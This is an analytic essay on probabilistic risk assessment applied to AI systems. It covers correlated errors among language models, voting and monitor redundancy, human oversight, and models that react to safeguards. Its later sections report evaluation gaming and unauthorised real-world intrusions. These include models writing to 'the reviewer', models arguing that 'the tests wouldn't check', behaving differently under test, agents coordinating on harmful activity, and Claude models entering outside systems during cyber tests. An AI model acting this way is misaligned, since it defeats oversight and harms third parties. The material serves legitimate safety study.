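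Apostolakis answers that nobody should use the findings of a PRA in a decision until independent experts have reviewed it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has made peer review part of its standard for reactor PRAs. Independent experts also reviewed the assessments of the International Space Station and the chemical weapons incinerator, and Apostolakis reports that such reviews led to significant changes.

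Rae and colleagues think standards help, especially those written for one industry. But they point out that the American standard mainly ensures that analysts document their work well enough for experts to review it. Experts must then judge whether an assessment meets the standard, and there is little evidence about how well they do this. The nine reviews show that reviewers find serious flaws, but we can't tell from them how many flaws the reviewers missed.

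To make reviews more systematic, Rae and colleagues sorted the known flaws of risk assessments into levels. At Level 1, the report is too incomplete for anyone to check, perhaps because it doesn't define the system's boundaries. At Level 2, the flaws outweigh the uncertainty the analysts set out to measure. An assessment that leaves out human error, software failures or organizational failures is at this level unless the report openly excludes them. A Level 3 assessment is roughly correct but somewhat distorted, for example because part of the calculation wrongly assumes independence. At Level 4, all that remains is disagreement that current science can't settle.

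By this scheme, a PRA that leaves out software can be sound if its title page says that it covers only hardware and operators. The defense offered by Vesely and colleagues, that a PRA is valid only within its stated limits, applies here. The PRA becomes misleading when someone presents its result as the plant's total risk, and Leveson's charge of false reassurance applies to that use.

Reviewers can probably catch a missing category more easily than a missing scenario. Anyone with a checklist can notice that a report has no section on software, but a reviewer who shared the designers' belief about the catalyst at Moerdijk would have approved the analysis. Researchers could measure the difference by planting both kinds of omission in a PRA and counting how many of each the reviewers find.

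Until someone does this, the reply from good practice is strongest for American reactors, which have a detailed standard, compulsory reviews and decades of data. It is much weaker as a defense of PRA in general, because someone who commissions a single assessment of a new type of machine has few of these protections.

### A claim that no accident could refute

A fault tree can include any event that someone can describe, so after any accident a defender can say that the method could have included the cause and that the analysts should have thought of it. This is true, but it would be true whatever had happened, so it gives no reason to expect the next PRA to miss fewer causes.

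Vesely and colleagues come close to this position. It is reasonable to blame a PRA's users for invalid assumptions and to say that one failure proves little statistically, but if both replies are accepted, almost no accident can be blamed on PRA.

Vesely and colleagues do suggest a real test, which is to compare the model's predictions with precursors, events that could have led to a serious accident but did not. Suppose PRAs predict that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and that its emergency generators then fail to start once in 100 times. In 1,000 reactor-years, there should be about 50 losses of power and 0.5 cases in which the generators also fail. If the model were right, five or more such cases would occur only about once in 6,000 times, so finding five in the records would be strong evidence that the model was wrong, whoever had applied it.

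Some other evidence for PRA offers no such test. An article from the American Nuclear Society credits PRA with improving safety and cites a large fall in the average estimated frequency of core damage over 30 years. These estimates come from the plants' own PRA models. The fall reflects real improvements in equipment, but it would not account for any cause of core damage missing from the models. The article also reports that plants were running more of the time, which is independent evidence of better operation but not of fewer undiscovered hazards.

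The defense that probabilistic risk assessment could include a factor critics say it omits becomes useful when practitioners say in advance which procedure an analyst should follow and what it should reveal. The Halden experiments met this condition, and some of the analysts' predictions were badly wrong.

STAMP needs the same discipline. After any accident, an investigator can say that someone or something did not control the system adequately, so the model always seems to fit. The fertilizer plant study was a better test of STPA because the team produced its list without knowing about the fire.

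### Do defenders caricature STAMP?

The published replies show little sign of attacking a strawman of STAMP, mainly because they rarely discuss it. Vesely and colleagues and Apostolakis wrote before Leveson's main paper on STAMP. The replies may be open to criticism for answering easier opponents.

Peter Ladkin, who does not specifically defend PRA, came closer to a caricature when he said Leveson had proposed a new conception of causality, which she denied. It would also be wrong to say that she ignores component failures or wants one method for every industry. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), Leveson tried to identify which properties of industries and systems make one approach more suitable than another.

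Leveson rejects calculating accident probabilities much more firmly than she rejects fault trees, so a defender of probabilistic risk assessment would hardly need to exaggerate her position on probabilities. Engineers who put STPA's unsafe control actions into fault trees and assign them probabilities describe STPA accurately, although she advises against using it this way.

Aven's remark about the limited attention to risk is fair if it means that Leveson offers no way to compare a likely accident with an unlikely one, but not if it means that she has no concept of risk. A manager with money to fix only one of two hazards needs such a comparison. Leveson suggests ranking hazards by how easily engineers can control them, which would sometimes put the less likely one first.

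## Does the common-cause reply hold for AI models?

Practitioners can defend how they treat shared causes of failure in reactor pumps and valves because they have counted how often such equipment fails together. Engineers now use AI models as backups for one another in much the same way. One model writes a program and another reviews it, or several models answer the same question and the system accepts the majority answer. To include such an arrangement in a fault tree, an analyst needs to know how often the models are wrong at the same time.

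### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and a voting program picks the majority's output. If each program failed on one input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, two given programs would both fail on one input in a million.

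In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later became PRA's best-known critic, published a test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing their work. Each program analyzed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and checked 241 results per case against a reference program.

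Six programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when only about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Having the programs written at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One program from California failed 97 times, and one from Virginia failed in 94 of those cases.

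Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to the difficulty of the mathematics rather than to the specification.

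On average, a single program failed about 700 times in the million cases, and a pair failed together about 13 times. That gives a β of roughly 0.02, about the same as for reactor pumps. If the programs failed independently, a pair would fail together about 0.36 times on average, so even this small β makes joint failures 36 times more common.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

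Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, though the group would have failed only about 0.3 times if its programs had failed independently. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed, while the rest failed about 415 times each, slightly more than the average single program. An engineer who picked three programs at random would probably get an excellent system, but might get one no better than a single program.

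### Inputs that are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. The average of θ(x) over the inputs that occur in use is p, the failure probability of a program chosen at random. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

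P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

Even at a low failure rate, the failures are independent only if the variance in difficulty is zero, meaning every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 2 percent of inputs are hard, that each program has an even chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails with probability p = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001, but the correct figure is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, fifty times higher. A beta-factor model would need a β of about 0.5 to match it, although the programmers never communicated and no single event disabled both programs.

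Adding a third program and taking a vote wouldn't help. On a hard input, the majority of three would still be wrong half the time, so the system would fail on 1 percent of inputs, just like a single program. If 60 percent of programs failed on hard inputs, voting would increase the failure rate, because a majority of three would be wrong on about 65 percent of those inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Getting the system's failure probability below one in a billion would take 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently. They had to invent the share of programs that fail on each input because nobody had measured it.

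Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a similar formula for two AI models with different error rates:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two models are always wrong together. When the error rates are equal and small, ρ is nearly the same as β. In the example with 2 percent hard inputs, ρ is 0.495. Researchers have measured ρ for many pairs of language models, so analysts can start from those measurements.

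### How often language models fail together

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time.

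This measure shows how often a voting program would see two models agree on an error, but not how often both are wrong in the first place. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the latter. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the number of independent votes in such a panel is

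n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models in the panel were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. Kohli also found that disagreement among the human judges explained little of the panel's shortfall. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ(x) measures what is difficult for models, so a designer can't reliably identify the dangerous inputs by what looks hard to a person.

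Studies of other tasks found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98 percent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs to solve 224 problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

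Pairwise correlations can also understate the chance that a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong together on 5.2 percent of the problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. That was only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

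An analyst should hesitate to use a correlation of 0.39 as a β of 0.39 in a safety assessment. Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time. At that error rate, a correlation of 0.39 raises the share of items that two models both get wrong from 11 percent, the rate under independence, to 19 percent. For models that erred once in 100 times, the same correlation would make joint errors 40 times as common as under independence, but it might not hold at such a low error rate. The student programs failed much more rarely, and the correlation between their failures was only about 0.02. Most of the published figures come from questions chosen to be difficult, whereas an analyst needs the correlation between rare errors in ordinary use.

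### What the models have in common

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) explains, for digital controls in reactors, that a common-cause failure requires a cause and a coupling factor, the condition that lets the cause affect several components. For valves, the coupling factor may be a shared maintenance crew or batch of grease. For AI models, the most likely coupling factors are shared training data, a common base model, training on another model's output, and the use of many copies of one model.

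Developers train language models on large, heavily overlapping collections of text, so an error that is common in the text can end up in models from rival companies. *Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 study of shared components, found that sharing training data reliably made different systems fail the same people. Results for systems built on the same base model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

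On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On the second, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often, while a shared company added only 2.2. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) show that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. They warn that people may rely more on AI to check AI as mistakes become harder to find.

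One plausible reason for the effect of accuracy is that developers first correct the mistakes peculiar to their own model, leaving mistakes on inputs that are hard for every model. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may similarly have removed the individual faults from the student programs and left the common ones. If so, β would tend to rise as p falls, and the number of joint failures would fall more slowly than the number of individual failures.

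A developer can also train a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is cheaper than collecting expert answers. The new model may then learn the old one's mistakes, even if the two differ in architecture and come from different companies. None of these studies isolates how much such training adds to the correlation, and outsiders often don't know which models a developer used. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no public explanation for the overlap.

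Copies of the same model differ only in the random choices they make when producing an answer. Running a model repeatedly averages out that randomness but not the errors that recur in every run. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows this for 15 small models estimating unfamiliar quantities. The random variation between runs of one model was independent, but the average errors of different models on the same item had a correlation of at least 0.6. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, voting among solutions from one model achieved less than 30 percent of the gain expected if errors were independent.

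A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, so one flaw can appear in all of them on the same day. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused. Assessors who assumed that each agent had an independent chance of refusing would have judged this practically impossible.

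### Three models and a vote

Fault trees can represent these dependencies with the same two techniques that work for valves. Suppose three models read a document that an earlier program copied incorrectly. The analyst can put "Document copied incorrectly" under all three models' failures as a shared basic event, like the power supply to the relief valves. The analyst can also add a general allowance for causes that nobody can name.

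*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on nine chemicals, ten times each. The models read official web pages about each chemical and listed its hazard warnings, and a voting program kept the warnings that a majority reported. The study then combined the results in a Bayesian network that included a beta factor and the chance that the voting program failed.

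They had not measured the shared fraction, so they tried values from 0 to 1. The upper estimate of the system's failure probability rose only from 0.062 to 0.072. This small rise does not show that shared causes are unimportant, because they defined the shared part as a fraction of the best model's failures, and the best model, GPT-5-mini, never failed. The term would miss a cause that affected only the two weaker models, even though those two can outvote the best one.

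On substances with several warnings, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 10 percent of runs and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 43 percent. Both would fail in about 4 percent of runs if their failures were independent, and in 10 percent if Qwen failed whenever Gemini did. They never failed together in the tests, but with so few substances this could easily be luck. An alpha-factor model would suit this system better because it has a separate term for causes that disable two of three components.

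The repeated runs also show that extra copies of a model can add little. Qwen omitted a warning for three of the substances in all ten runs, so a majority vote among ten copies would not have corrected the omissions.

The vote gave only one wrong result, when a server error removed Gemini's answer and the two remaining models disagreed because Qwen left out a warning. The network did not include this case, but a fault tree easily could. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if the voting program failed 5 percent of the time, the system might do no better than Gemini alone.

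Choosing which components to group is as much of a problem for AI as it was at Bhopal. An analyst would naturally group three language models that do the same job, but might treat a model's safety training, its output filter and a second model that monitors the first as separate layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven AI safety techniques with seven ways they could fail, and notes that several layers add nothing if they all fail under the same conditions.

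### Looking for shared errors

A measured correlation shows that two models fail together, but it doesn't identify the cause. Knight and Leveson could read the students' code and trace shared failures to its use of cosines. Nobody can yet read the causes of a language model's errors from its weights in the same way, so analysts mostly have to look for patterns in the errors.

Finding shared errors usually requires knowing the correct answers, but Gorbett and colleagues can detect some without them. They give two models a pair of contradictory claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. The method misses cases in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. These errors may be more dangerous because the models appear certain.

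Tieman and Markou try to identify, before any test, which models are likely to fail together. They compress pairs of responses from 38 models to measure how much structure the responses share. Pairs of models whose responses shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, and groups of five models chosen for sharing less structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote.

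Choosing models from different families is a simpler precaution, but Gorbett and colleagues found that it helps less than one might expect. Across 15 models, it reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the models' verdicts were read another way. The formula helps to explain this. For two models that are each wrong 1 percent of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from about 0.37 to 0.27 percent. Halving both error rates while ρ stays at 0.36 would reduce them to 0.18 percent, so if a model from another family is less accurate, the lower correlation can easily fail to make up for its extra errors.

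### When the inputs or the models change

In one respect, dependence is easier to measure for AI models than for valves, because anyone with access to two models can give them the same questions and count the joint errors. Chen's experiments with dozens of models cost about $270, while the database of common-cause events at American reactors now grows by only a few events a year. For a fixed set of questions, models and instructions, the result is as defensible as a beta factor for pumps, and often rests on more data.

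Supporting a very small probability still takes a great many tests, as it does for ordinary software, and the answer key must be almost perfect. If 0.5 percent of its answers were wrong, two flawless models would appear to fail together on 0.5 percent of the questions, the same rate as for the two programs in the example with hard inputs.

The measurement also depends on which inputs the system receives. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the mix of inputs stays the same. In the example, if hard inputs rose from 2 to 10 percent, joint failures would rise from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, even though neither program had changed. The form of a question can matter too. Chen found that on a set of graduate-level science questions, the models almost never all failed on the same question when they chose from a list of answers, but they all failed on 12.7 percent of the questions when they had to write their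 own answers.

An attacker trying to get a harmful request past both a model and its monitor changes the mix of inputs by looking for ones that defeat both. If the attacker can find the hard 2 percent in the example, the chance that both programs fail rises from 0.5 to 25 percent. An average over ordinary inputs can't give a defensible estimate of this risk, because the attacker chooses the input after the designer has chosen the safeguards. Tests may also be a poor guide if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently.

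Developers also replace AI models within months, and sometimes update one without changing its name, whereas a reactor pump may stay in service for decades. Tunctürk and colleagues used two commercial models without selecting dated versions, so someone who uses the same names later might get different models. They suggest repeating the assessment whenever a model, its instructions or its use changes. If more accurate models do share more errors, a correlation measured on last year's models will tend to be too low for this year's.

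An engineer can rely less on this number by calculating the risk with β = 1, which assumes the second model gives no protection. If the result is still acceptable, the exact correlation hardly matters. If it isn't, a different kind of safeguard is probably worth more than a third model. For the pressure tank, that could be a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens under pressure regardless of what the AI models output.

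## Do the other replies hold for learned components?

Practitioners answer the criticism about design errors by modeling functional failures, comparing what a system does with what it has to do. For the relief valve, this meant comparing two gas flows. An engineer who trains a camera system to recognize pedestrians has no requirement that definite to compare its output with.

### Required performance without a specification

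Engineers can write a requirement for the whole car, such as "Stop before hitting anyone", but nobody can write a rule for which patterns of pixels are a person, so engineers train the system on labeled pictures instead. The pictures serve as the specification, but they don't specify what the system should do in cases unlike the ones they contain. When the system fails to detect someone, there is no faulty line of code to find, so engineers can't use Leveson and Harvey's method of working backward through a program's statements.

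The car industry already recognizes functional failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing is faulty. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. These standards direct companies to look for such inadequacies, but an analyst who wants a probability has to measure it.

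The usual way to do this is to replace the missing specification with people's verdicts on individual cases, and to weight the cases by how often they occur. The mix of inputs expected in use is called the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses it to define the probability of misclassification:

λ = sum over inputs x of P(x) × F(x)

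Here P(x) is the chance that x is the next input, and F(x) is 1 if the component misclassifies x and 0 if it doesn't. This measure extends the probability of failure on demand that analysts use for valves and shutdown systems, so they can use the result directly in a fault tree. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points out that an estimate from testing is sound only if the test set represents the operational profile.

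Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that an average over the profile can hide poor performance in particular conditions. They trained an object detector on a large public collection of driving images and tested it on images not used in training. It found 65 percent of people overall (16,101 of 24,650), 65 percent in clear daylight and 58 percent on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

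Twenty-two is a small sample, so Herd and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 6/24, or 25 percent. By the usual statistics, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent, a wide range but still well below 65 percent. Fog hardly affects the overall figure because so few of the images were foggy. On a route where a tenth of the people appeared in such fog, the detector would find about 61 percent of all the people, and an engineer who looked only at that total would not know that the danger was in the fog.

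These are not accident probabilities, because a detector that misses a person in one image may detect them in the next, and the car may also have radar. To estimate the probability of a collision from missed detections, an analyst needs a model of the whole car, and such models often assume a value for the probability of a perception failure. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), for example, sets it at 0.001 in some runs and 0.0001 in others. Comparing the runs shows how strongly the accident rate depends on perception, but the analyst still has to find out which value, if either, is right.

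Herd and colleagues' method can produce an overall estimate from the detector's performance in each situation and how often that situation occurs. But someone has to choose the situations, and theirs came from the labels in the image collection, such as weather and time of day. Poor detection of people in wheelchairs would show up in the results only if someone had thought to label wheelchairs.

The data also have to record enough about each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car may carry out its planned maneuver. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. They calculate how much failure-free operation a very cautious assessor would need to regain confidence after one failure. In one illustrative case, an assessor whose records showed which kind of failure had occurred needed about ten trillion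 further successes. An assessor who knew only that something had failed needed about a thousandth as many, and would have thought this cautious.

It can be hard even to tell whether the monitor was right. If it intervenes and the car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to simulate it. Salako and Muhammad also find that a long run without failures can mislead. If the assessor doubts that successive results are independent, worst-case confidence rises at first as the run grows, then falls toward zero, because a long spell of easy conditions could produce the same record.

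The reply about design errors partly holds for a learned component with a narrow job. Analysts can represent its functional failures and measure the common ones, for one version and a known mix of inputs. The reply is much weaker for a general-purpose language model, because its developer doesn't know what people will ask of it. If the model works as an agent, taking many actions in a row, each action also changes what it encounters next, so a new version changes the mix of inputs too.

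### People who supervise AI

Many companies deal with this uncertainty by having a person check the model's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. A PRA of such a system needs an estimate of the probability that the person will catch a mistake.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, separates two parts of the supervisor's job. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to notice that the AI is behaving inadequately and decide whether to override it. Handover is fairly close to what human reliability analysts already study, since reactor operators also take over when automatic systems stop. Error detection is closer to the Halden task in which every crew missed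 the leaking valve because nothing prompted them to look again.

An event tree can represent error detection with two branches, one for whether the AI's output is right and one for whether the supervisor accepts it. Let a be the chance that the output is wrong, m the chance that the supervisor accepts a wrong output, and r the chance that the supervisor replaces a right output with a wrong one. Then

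P(wrong result) = a × m + (1 − a) × r

Suppose the AI is wrong once in 100 times and the supervisor accepts 30 percent of its mistakes. If the supervisor also changes one right answer in 100 to a wrong one, the combined error rate is 0.003 + 0.0099, or about 0.013, which is worse than the AI alone. If the supervisor does this to only one right answer in 1,000, the combined rate falls to about 0.004. An analyst therefore needs both rates, m and r, and how they change with the supervisor's workload, the rarity of mistakes, and how convincing the mistakes look.

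Existing data cover few of these questions. According to *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), the data behind the NRC's IDHEAS methods include 20 factors that influence performance and give error probabilities for 555 combinations of conditions and actions. One factor is how transparent a plant's control systems are to its staff, which is relevant to AI. But the NRC lacked error data from fully digital control rooms, so it had to ask Idaho National Laboratory to go back to earlier studies for the effects of automation, self-checking and checking by colleagues. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, mention only a few studies of how AI and human operators interact.

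Without such data, multiplying separate miss rates can understate how often a person and an AI both miss a hazard. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss a hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of the time. But a researcher who reads the assistant's list first may stop looking once it seems complete. The THERP rule for moderate dependence would raise the researcher's miss rate for hazards the assistant missed from 20 to 31 percent, and the joint rate to about 9 percent. That rule is meant for two human tasks, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for a person checking a machine.

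It is better to measure the pair together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* also cites clinical studies in which diagnostic errors fell from 22 to 12 percent when doctors had AI support. That result already includes the effect of any dependence between doctor and software, but it applies only to those doctors, that software and that kind of case. There is reason for caution in applying it to another system. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 percent of their work to reach the same reliability.

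Researchers could get the missing numbers much as at Halden, by planting known mistakes in an AI model's output and counting how many its supervisors accept. They would probably have to repeat this for new models, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The reply that PRA can include human error therefore holds for supervisors of AI in the sense that PRA can represent their errors, but at present most of the probabilities would be guesses.

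### When the hazard responds to the analysis

A probability on a branch of an event tree also assumes that the hazard doesn't react to the safeguard. This is true of a flood, which doesn't choose to strike the weakest part of a dam. Risk analysts argued about the assumption after the September 11 attacks, when the US Department of Homeland Security began to use PRA for terrorism.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended applying probabilistic risk analysis to terrorism. They proposed to estimate risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and a natural or engineered hazard.

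Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on what they know, and that they may know more than the analyst and may have seen the analysis itself. If attackers read a ranking of likely attacks and avoid those at the top because the defender will be ready for them, the ranking becomes wrong. If they instead choose whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking turns out to be right.

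Their main example works even if the analysis stays secret. An attacker can strike one of two ports. An attack would succeed with probability 0.3 at port A and 0.6 at port B, and would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce those deaths to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at each port. Under a simple PRA, the attacker is expected to strike B, so defending B alone looks best. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, there is a 40 percent chance that they learn it would fail and turn to A. Defending B alone then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while defending both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

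Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that Brown and Cox's methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox responded that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is right, but a counterexample doesn't show how large the errors are in practice.

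The two sides disagree less about what a model can represent. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's information with decision trees or game trees, and write that the usefulness of PRA depends on how it is done. When the defender doesn't know what information the attacker has, they recommend considering every probability consistent with what the defender does know and choosing the action whose worst case is least bad. In the example, defending both ports limits the deaths to 200,000 whichever port the attacker chooses.

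An AI model can respond to a safeguard without a terrorist's intentions, because training rewards whatever gets a good score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company undid three days of one model's training in February 2026, after the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. In a later model's training, Anthropic looked for cases where the model recognized a rule and then argued its way around it. The most common argument, in 42 percent of those cases, was that the tests wouldn't check.

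If a model behaves differently when it treats a situation as a test, test results don't measure how often it does harm in real use. Suppose it does something harmful in 1 in 1,000 situations that it treats as tests and 1 in 20 that it treats as real. It recognizes 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real situations for tests. Testers will see harm in 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6 percent of cases. In real use, the rate will be 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4.5 percent. More tests of the same kind will make the 0.6 percent estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 4.5 percent.

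A fault tree can include "Model treats the situation as a test" as a condition, but measuring it is difficult. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disagree about why newer Claude models did better in safety tests. One explanation is improved training and the other is that the models recognized the tests. A PRA could use the improved results only if the first explanation is correct.

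### Tests that reached real systems

In other cases, a model that mistakes a real situation for a test may do more harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organizations' computer systems without permission. Anthropic had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the outside company that built the tests had left the internet connection open, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

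A simple fault tree has "Model enters a real system during a test" at the top and an AND gate below it, with two basic events:

- C: the internet connection is open
- D: the model discounts evidence that its surroundings are real

This fits the model Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated despite strong evidence against it. It doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.7, which recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The tree therefore needs another event, S, for a model that takes a real target for a permitted one. It also needs U, for nobody stopping the run in time. The top event then occurs when

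C and (D or S) and U

Nobody was monitoring these tests as they ran, so U was certain. If the analyst also cautiously assumes that the model will misjudge its situation, the expression reduces to C, and one wrong setting is enough to cause the failure. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in August, when it wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense. An analyst who had drawn this tree before the tests could have warned the company of this without estimating any probability.

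A calculation from the tree could also go wrong because C and D are not independent. The open connection made the prompt false, whereas with the connection closed, a model that believed the prompt would have been right. An analyst would have missed this dependence by measuring how well Claude judged its surroundings in properly sealed tests and multiplying that figure by the chance of an open connection.

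Finding another figure for D is hard. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. But this rate combines the chance of an open connection with the chance that the model misuses it. Anthropic later simulated the situation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. That figure is probably too high for ordinary tests, because another AI model was trying to provoke bad behavior. And whenever a model did harm in these runs, its reasoning correctly treated something about the situation as fake. The analyst needs to know how often a model reaches that conclusion when the conclusion is wrong.

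A control-loop account starts with what each controller believed. Claude controlled its own actions, and its process model, taken from the prompt, was that everything within reach belonged to the exercise. It received feedback to the contrary and explained it away. Anthropic's staff and the outside company were also controllers, and they too believed that the tests were sealed. They had not checked every path to the internet, and they generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterward. Controllers at each level therefore held the same false belief, and the people who could have corrected it received no feedback in time.

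At a higher level, Anthropic controlled the models' behavior through training. Much of that training takes place in simulated environments, and Anthropic thinks this may have biased its models toward concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. In this account the prompt is a prominent cause, whereas in the fault tree it only affects the probability of D. The account also leads to a specific remedy. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction can't become false when a setting is wrong.

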